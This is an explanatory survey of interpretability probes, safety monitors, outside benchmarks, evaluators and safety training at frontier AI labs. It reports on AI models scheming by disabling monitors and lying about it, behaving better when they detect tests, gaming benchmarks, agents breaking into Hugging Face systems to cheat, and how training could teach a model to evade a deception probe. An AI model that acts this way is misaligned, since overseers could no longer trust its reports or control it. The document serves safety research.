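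An example with two neurons and three features shows how superposition works and when it fails. Suppose the features are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart, and $b$ is 0. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three features are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so the autoencoder recovers the first feature exactly. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, they interfere with each other and the autoencoder assigns each a strength of only 0.5.

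To find out what the features meant, the researchers had GPT-4 describe the texts that activated each one. A language model then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other texts, and the feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while a feature for legal terms scored 0.19, meaning its label was only loosely accurate. On average, the features scored much better than single neurons or the directions that older statistical methods found, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the model's last layer.

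Cunningham's group came from EleutherAI, Apollo Research and other organisations outside the frontier developers. It built on a post by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, which *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) dates to 2022. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, its own study of autoencoders on a language model, in October 2023, according to the references in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026). That was weeks after Cunningham's paper, so the two projects must have run in parallel.

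The outside group also drew on the companies' work, citing Anthropic's 2022 work for the superposition hypothesis and using a scoring method from OpenAI. Anthropic's later use of autoencoders therefore does not count here as adopting an outside method, and there is no meaningful lag to calculate.

### A disappointing test at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In a later post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team concluded that it had made tactical errors. It had been improving the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features without knowing what level of either would make an autoencoder useful.

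In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tested autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including those with a jailbreak, which is text that tricks a model into complying. They expected them to do well because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so should cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

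Researchers trained classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models, using 4,046 examples. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

- An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
- A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training data.
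- With about 20 features, the classifier fitted the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.
- Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Linear probes also did worse when the researchers trained them on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the originals, apparently because the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information. The autoencoder did help the team discover that harmful and harmless prompts in the data differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended in brackets. The team fixed this flaw before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes.

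Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they did not call the method useless. Their decision also relied on negative results from other projects. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could match autoencoders even at finding flaws in datasets. That study is not fully independent, because two of its five authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were also on the DeepMind team.

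Others thought research on sparse autoencoders was worth continuing. The probing researchers themselves wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that a future form of autoencoder might still prove useful, and that people with a promising direction could reasonably pursue it. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results come from using autoencoders to act on concepts researchers already know. A supervised probe is better at that because it is trained on examples of the concept. They think autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for.

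This distinction explains most of the results, but it assumes that the features an autoencoder finds are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this assumption on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong features. Real activations may behave differently, but the result supports DeepMind's criticism of judging autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations.

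Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December 2025 the DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work it could check on practical tasks. One critic argues in *the pragmatic interpretability trap* that this favours improving scores over helping people understand the model. The objection is reasonable for research meant to produce understanding, but a team that needs a working monitor has less reason to worry about it.

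### Monitoring Gemini

Smith and colleagues had been surprised by how well linear probes worked, and predicted that developers could use them as monitors that needed little computation. In January 2026 Kramár, Engels and colleagues, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, described how Google DeepMind had developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Four of the seven authors had also worked on the autoencoder test. The team reports that its findings informed the deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses, but doesn't specify the exact design deployed.

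Probes are attractive mainly because they add little computation. They reuse activations that the monitored model has to calculate anyway, whereas using a second language model to read every prompt can double the computation required.

The simplest way to apply a probe to a whole prompt is to score each token and take the average, but this fails on long prompts. Suppose a user hides a 100-token attack in 900,000 tokens of harmless code, and the probe scores each attack token at 5 and every other token at −1. The average is about −0.999, compared with −1 without the attack. In DeepMind's tests, a linear probe of this kind missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

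Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the attack, but a single misleading token can then cause a false alarm. One probe of this type flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers chose a compromise, which averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average:

$$\text{score} = \max_t\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\, v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $a_j$ is a learned weight that gives some tokens more influence. The probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is no longer strictly linear. The full version uses ten such sets of scores and weights.

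| | Linear probe, average | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The team trained the chosen probe only on short prompts. An older design did about as well when trained on long prompts, but that training cost 22 times as much.

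Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of their probe outperformed every language model they tested. But in their detailed results, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest overall error, at 2.0% compared with 2.5% for that variant, though the uncertainty is large enough that this order could be wrong. The difference in cost is much clearer, because the probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models.

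False alarms remain a problem even at low rates. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 100 attacks, while a false alarm rate of 0.7% produces about 7,000 false alarms. The researchers therefore also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model examines only the uncertain ones. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

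### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic published a similar system the same month, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lead author, Hoagy Cunningham, had led the outside paper on sparse autoencoders. By 2026 he worked at Anthropic, where he led the work on how to build and test the probes.

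DeepMind's study covers only prompts, while Anthropic's probe also monitors the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway. The probe combines activations from all the model's layers but still takes very little compute. The researchers estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about eight billion.

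A probe that must judge an unfinished answer is difficult to train, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared paragraph. Anthropic instead gives the error at each token $t$ a weight that depends on the probe's own score there, $\bar{z}_t$, averaged over the latest 16 tokens:

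$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar{z}_s}}$$

A token with a score of 2 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with little penalty, as long as it gives the dangerous part a high score later. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one such alarm would cut off the user's answer.

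In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination works better than either alone, probably because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused. The new system needed about 40 times less computing than a version that used a language model to check every exchange.

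These figures come from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025, in which the system ran on real traffic but its verdicts didn't affect users. Cunningham and colleagues also describe the system as guarding that model, so Anthropic appears to have put it into service. The published measurements don't cover how it performs when attackers can see its refusals.

Paid testers attacked the version with probes directly. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability and no single trick that worked on all eight target questions. Testers had found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the version without probes. That rate predicts about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence that the new system is safer. The main argument for the probes is that they use little compute.

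Linear probes took more than nine years to get from Alain and Bengio's 2016 paper to the start of the shadow deployment, far longer than any component of gpt-oss took. Most of that time passed before anyone needed this kind of monitor. The 2016 paper was about understanding image networks, and there were no chatbots to monitor then. Both companies also relied on much more recent research. DeepMind, for example, took the idea of rolling averages from a 2025 paper.

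### Inside Claude's system cards

Anthropic uses steering and sparse autoencoders to test its models before release. The best-known example is its testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Anthropic's existing alignment tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, which was unexpectedly low. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

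Anthropic's interpretability researchers made a steering vector for this awareness of being tested. They subtracted it while the model ran, which is the same operation as in Turner's paper with the sign reversed, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team described this work in late 2025, at most 28 months after Turner's paper.

Anthropic repeated the experiment for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with less striking results. The system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly misuse and cooperation with harmful operator instructions, and limited effects elsewhere. Steering reduced how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test, but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of this.

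Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may really behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse. In the second case, it would also be suspicious of a real attacker, so the tests would not be misleading. A third possibility is that steering makes the model work less well, as it did with OPT. Adding other vectors of the same size would help rule that out.

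The system cards also report on autoencoder features. Anthropic monitored feature activations in Claude Opus 4.5 while investigating cases where the model had deceived by omission. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through that 2026 model. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

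Anthropic also made steering vectors for emotions by comparing activations on stories about characters with different feelings. Surprisingly, vectors for positive emotions made the model take destructive actions more often, and vectors for negative emotions made it take them less often.

In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model sometimes takes reckless actions on a user's behalf, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these are transgressions. The strength of such evidence depends on how accurately the features are labelled. A feature called "guilt" may also respond to other people's guilt, or to crime fiction. The cards are most convincing where Anthropic changed the activations and observed a change in behaviour, because that result doesn't depend on the label alone.

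### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended LatentQA, a 2024 method from another group.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. A researcher saves some activations from the original model and writes a question for the oracle, with a placeholder token for each saved vector. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each saved vector $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

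$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Without training, the copy interprets these additions poorly. Karvonen and colleagues trained it with LoRA on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the saved activations. Training an eight-billion-parameter model this way took ten hours on one H100.

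They then tested whether the oracle could reveal information a model had been trained to hide. In one test, models were trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. In another, models secretly followed an encoded instruction, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Methods that use only a model's text output outperformed the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

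In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists activation oracles among the tools it tried, alongside autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how some features affect others. The card came out two months after the paper. But four of the paper's authors, including one of its two supervisors, worked at Anthropic, so this is joint work and the short lag doesn't show how quickly the company adopts outside methods.

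The oracle's answers are harder to check than a probe's score. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the method's problems, and notes that there is no established way to verify that an answer reflects the activations. An oracle might also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case it would appear to reveal the model's thinking but add nothing to what the text already showed.

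### Training on the signals

All the uses described so far are for testing or monitoring. A developer could also use a probe in training, by penalising the model whenever the probe detects deception. No frontier developer is known to have documented doing this with a released model.

According to *Section 4b* of the same third-party notes, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and checked them for features associated with deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and distress. This monitoring doesn't mean that the features influenced the reward.

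There is a good argument for keeping the two apart. Suppose a developer adds a probe's output to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Suppose the probe reads only the first of two neurons, with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -1.5$, and the model's activation is (3, 0) when it deceives. The probe then gives an 82% probability of deception. Training can reduce this by making the model stop deceiving. But it can also move the activation to (0, 3), so that later layers get the same information from the other neuron. The probability then falls to 18%, although the model still deceives. If deception helps with the task, the second solution may give a lower total loss.

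Alain and Bengio's rule that a probe must not influence the model prevents this problem. A developer that breaks the rule could train a new probe but would need new examples of deception, which are harder to collect once the old probe has stopped working.

Training could also weaken a signal indirectly. If a developer keeps adjusting its training data until the alarming features disappear, it is selecting partly for models that don't trigger its detectors. This pressure is much weaker than that of training directly against the detectors, because the developer makes only a few such choices, compared with an optimizer's many thousands of updates.

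The argument doesn't establish how often a model would learn to evade a probe. A pretrained model may use the same direction for many other purposes, which would make it hard to move, and a developer could keep some probes out of training to check whether their results still match those of the probes used in training. Researchers already train models with losses that act on activations, as in circuit breakers, a safety training method. Those losses are meant to change the model's behaviour, so a developer can judge them by how the model behaves. A probe for hidden deception is most valuable when behaviour gives no warning, and then the developer would have no easy way to notice that training had disabled the probe.

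## Outside benchmarks and evaluators

Probes and steering vectors work on a model's activations, but most tests measure only its behaviour. Outside tests of this kind reach developers in two ways. In the first, a university group or company publishes a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and the developer's staff run it. OpenAI began using SWE-bench, a Princeton-led test of software repair, this way. In the second, a developer gives an outside organisation access to a model, before or after release, to run its own tests. METR and Apollo Research, which test for dangerous abilities and covert misbehaviour, mostly work this way.

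Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark once the model is on sale. An evaluator with private access can design new tests and study unreleased models, but only on terms the developer accepts.

A test can also influence training:

- The developer may treat the score as a target and keep whatever changes to the data or training raise it.
- It may copy the format of the test to make training tasks.
- The tasks and their answers may end up in the training text, which researchers call contamination.

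### Building SWE-bench

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* as a harder and more realistic test than HumanEval, whose problems mostly need only a few lines of code. Six of the seven researchers were at Princeton and one was at the University of Chicago. They took their tasks from GitHub, the website where many programmers keep their code. Users there open issues to report bugs or request features, and programmers propose changes to the code in pull requests.

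1. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects.
2. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that also changed the project's tests.
3. They ran the tests before and after each change, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing.

This left 2,294 tasks. For each one, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the repair, which averages 438,000 lines, and writes a change. A program then runs the project's tests, which the model hasn't seen. The change must pass the tests that failed before the human repair and passed after it, without breaking anything that worked before.

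In October 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a simple search program chose which files to show it. It solved 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the human programmer had edited, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty.

The group also used its method to make training data. It collected 19,000 more pairs of issues and repairs from 37 projects outside the benchmark, to prevent contamination, and fine-tuned two versions of Meta's CodeLlama on them with LoRA. Both solved only 0.7% of the benchmark when the search program chose the files, though the larger one solved about 4% when it had the files the human programmer had edited. The method works on any Python project with good tests, and those tests automatically score each solution as right or wrong, which reinforcement learning on code needs.

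### OpenAI's screened version

By 13 August 2024, ten months after the SWE-bench paper, OpenAI had documented its use of the university benchmark in risk assessment. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that it was one of several tests the company used to judge whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities.

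OpenAI had found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, the issue described a function that ignored one of its options, but the hidden test required a warning whose exact wording the programmers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for the new version, SWE-bench Verified, and favoured the hardest ones.

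GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of those in the original SWE-bench. Scores rose partly because the Verified tasks were easier, but they also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones. Jimenez and Yang helped create Verified, so it counts as joint work with OpenAI, while SWE-bench itself came from outside.

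The scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model search files and run commands. On a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. Scores from different developers are therefore hard to compare unless the developers used the same scaffold.

### Why OpenAI dropped it

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

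They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix with a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that wasn't in the description. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three issues, but the task description covered only one.

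The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were ones that were hard for o3, and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that failed all 82 and solved every other task would score 83.6%, so once scores reached 80.9%, the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models had probably seen the tasks in training, since both the code and the repairs were public. The audit found evidence of this. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months, though leaked knowledge may not explain all 31 solutions.

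OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. For one task, Gemini reproduced both when given only the task's identification number. The 12 projects are public and many developers include them in their ordinary training data, so these results don't show that any company trained on the answers deliberately.

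OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026, 18 months after it released that version of the benchmark. OpenAI competes with other companies on it, so it isn't neutral, but Epoch AI also labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks also come from the history of real software projects. OpenAI later reported that frontier models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also said it had begun a similar audit to check the benchmark for flaws.

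### METR's time horizon

A benchmark's percentage score is not very informative once models solve nearly every solvable task. METR instead measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years there, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop tests of AI models, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR published the time horizon measure in March 2025, so by the rule used here the measure came from outside OpenAI.

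To calculate a horizon, METR needs an estimate of how long each task takes a skilled person. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\log_2(h/t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the logarithm is zero, so the chance is 50%.

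Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths. The best fit is $h = 32$ minutes and $\beta = 0.76$:

| Time a person needs | Model's successes | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 9 of 10 | 91% |
| 16 minutes | 7 of 10 | 68% |
| 64 minutes | 3 of 10 | 32% |
| 256 minutes | 1 of 10 | 9% |

The same curve reaches 80% at about nine minutes, so a 32-minute horizon doesn't mean that anyone can rely on the model for half-hour jobs. The scale measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works.

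The method has no fixed maximum score, but it still needs tasks that the model fails. If a better model solved all 40 tasks in the example, the data would put no upper limit on its horizon. METR would have to add longer tasks, and timing people on those is slow and expensive.

OpenAI has used METR's tests for several releases. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company states that METR, Apollo and others received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. OpenAI also lists the time horizon among the outside tests of GPT-5, released in August 2025, so it adopted the measure within five months of publication. But METR already had a working relationship with OpenAI when it published the measure. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that METR tested GPT-4o in 2024, after the text version was public.

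METR also uses the measure when it reviews developers' risk assessments. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, draws on METR's horizon estimates and on material that Anthropic showed only to METR. That material included five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Apollo's tests for covert misbehaviour

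Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developer or user doesn't share. A test might give a model a goal and access to a company's files. One file shows that a monitoring program will interfere with that goal, and the model's system permissions let it switch the program off. The researchers observe whether it does, and whether it tells the truth when they ask about it afterwards.

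In December 2024, Apollo Research reported that several of the six frontier models it tested were capable of scheming, according to its overview *Scheming research*. Apollo had strongly pushed the models to pursue their goal, so the result shows that they could scheme in such a situation, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

By then, Apollo had already tested GPT-4o for OpenAI, alongside METR. The work has continued up to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, which Apollo tested for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, comparing it with recent models and with versions from before its release.

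In the 2025 study *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI trained models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. Apollo and OpenAI then used outside tests to compare the models' behaviour before and after the training. Covert actions became much rarer but did not disappear. Measurements by an outside group are more persuasive than a developer's evaluation of its own training, though OpenAI also took part in this study.

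A lower rate of misbehaviour is still hard to interpret, because the models sometimes behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's tests. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, points out more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the outside tests, and anything closely resembling them, out of training.

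### What made the tests usable

SWE-bench was the easiest to adopt because any developer could download it and get a score without human judges or anyone's permission. The time horizon also suits automatic scoring, but it is harder for a developer to build its own version because it depends on measuring how long people take to do the tasks. Apollo's tests are the hardest to score. A program can check whether a model switched off a monitor, but deciding whether a false statement was deliberate takes more judgement.

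SWE-bench was attractive because its tasks were real repairs to well-known software, but this also made it unreliable. The answers were already public, and some of the tests checked details that only the original programmers knew. Apollo can invent situations whose answers aren't online, but a model may recognise them as tests.

Neither approach guarantees much about behaviour outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the test's specific settings.

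Private access makes up for some of this, because an evaluator can examine a model's reasoning, its training and the developer's records as well as its answers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the developers used and monitored AI. Each developer decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.

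### Who chooses the evaluators

Critics object that a developer can pick tests on which its model does well and evaluators who are unlikely to embarrass it. This matters less for public benchmarks, because others can run the tests the developer left out, and more for unreleased models, which nobody else can test.

For a long time, developers promised outside evaluators little. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found provisions on accountability in all 12 policies it examined, but described them as intentions to set up oversight. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* stated that METR had no formal agreements guaranteeing access at the time, only informal pilots.

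The companies went further in September 2026, after a series of incidents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that in one of them, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

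The agreements that followed vary a good deal. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports the terms at Anthropic, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcements that give the terms at OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six people, with roughly the internal access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | no veto on findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
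| SecureBio at Anthropic | one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Under its agreement, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

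OpenAI also signed with METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge because each group gets only the access OpenAI thinks its project needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which are less demanding than employee-level access.

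Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research* page, though companies give it free use of their models. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, is less financially independent. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

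Formal access may also be less useful to outside evaluators if staff are afraid to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

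METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is an early example of what deep access can produce. It came from a separate project that began before the September pledges. METR's researchers interviewed staff and studied internal data over about 11 weeks, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive was calling for slower progress, so the company's control over the project evidently did not prevent unwelcome conclusions.

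But Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR acknowledging that the redactions covered some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

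## Safety training methods

When a model misbehaves in tests, its developer can try to train the behaviour out or prevent it from developing. Outside researchers have published many methods for this. One, inoculation prompting, appeared in October 2025, and within four months Anthropic had documented using it on a released model. OpenAI removes dangerous material from its pretraining data, but it began doing so before the best-known outside study of the practice. Circuit breakers and unlearning date from 2024 or earlier, but no frontier developer appears to have documented using either on a released model.

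### Asking for the bad behaviour

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* (2025), a summary by the policy group ARI, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling users it was insecure. The model then said that AI should enslave humans. Emergent misalignment matters to developers because reinforcement learning on code can accidentally reward cheating, for example when a program passes the tests without solving the problem.

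Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples in the training data but adds an instruction to behave badly. For example, a solution that cheats might follow a prompt saying that the code only has to pass the given test. After training, the developer drops the instruction. If the method works, the model learns to cheat on request and rarely cheats otherwise.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that an instruction asking for the bad answer makes that answer less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. Suppose a model would give a particular cheating answer 1% of the time after an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time after a prompt that asks for cheating. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so the instruction lowers it from 4.61 to 0.11. If the answer is a single choice, the push towards it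 is proportional to one minus the probability, which falls from 0.99 to 0.10.

A second paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* came out the same month. In it, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on four datasets that each taught a useful skill together with an unwanted behaviour. They also tested whether candidate instructions that produced the behaviour more strongly before training worked better as inoculations.

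| Useful skill | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | passing the visible test by hard-coding the answer | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews | giving higher ratings when a review mentions ambiance | 0.90 |
| Finding common divisors | agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | harassment | 0.69 |

Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four cases. In the coding test with Alibaba's Qwen 2 model, two of the four instructions left the model better at solving problems than before training, although every solution in the training data was a cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding a particular programming language, did much worse.

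The instruction's wording could matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. The method also requires the developer to know in advance which behaviour to ask for.

Tan and colleagues mostly fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. In their simplest experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. In a more practical test, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. The models still learned the narrow habits in the data, such as writing insecure code, probably because the instruction described only the broader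 malice.

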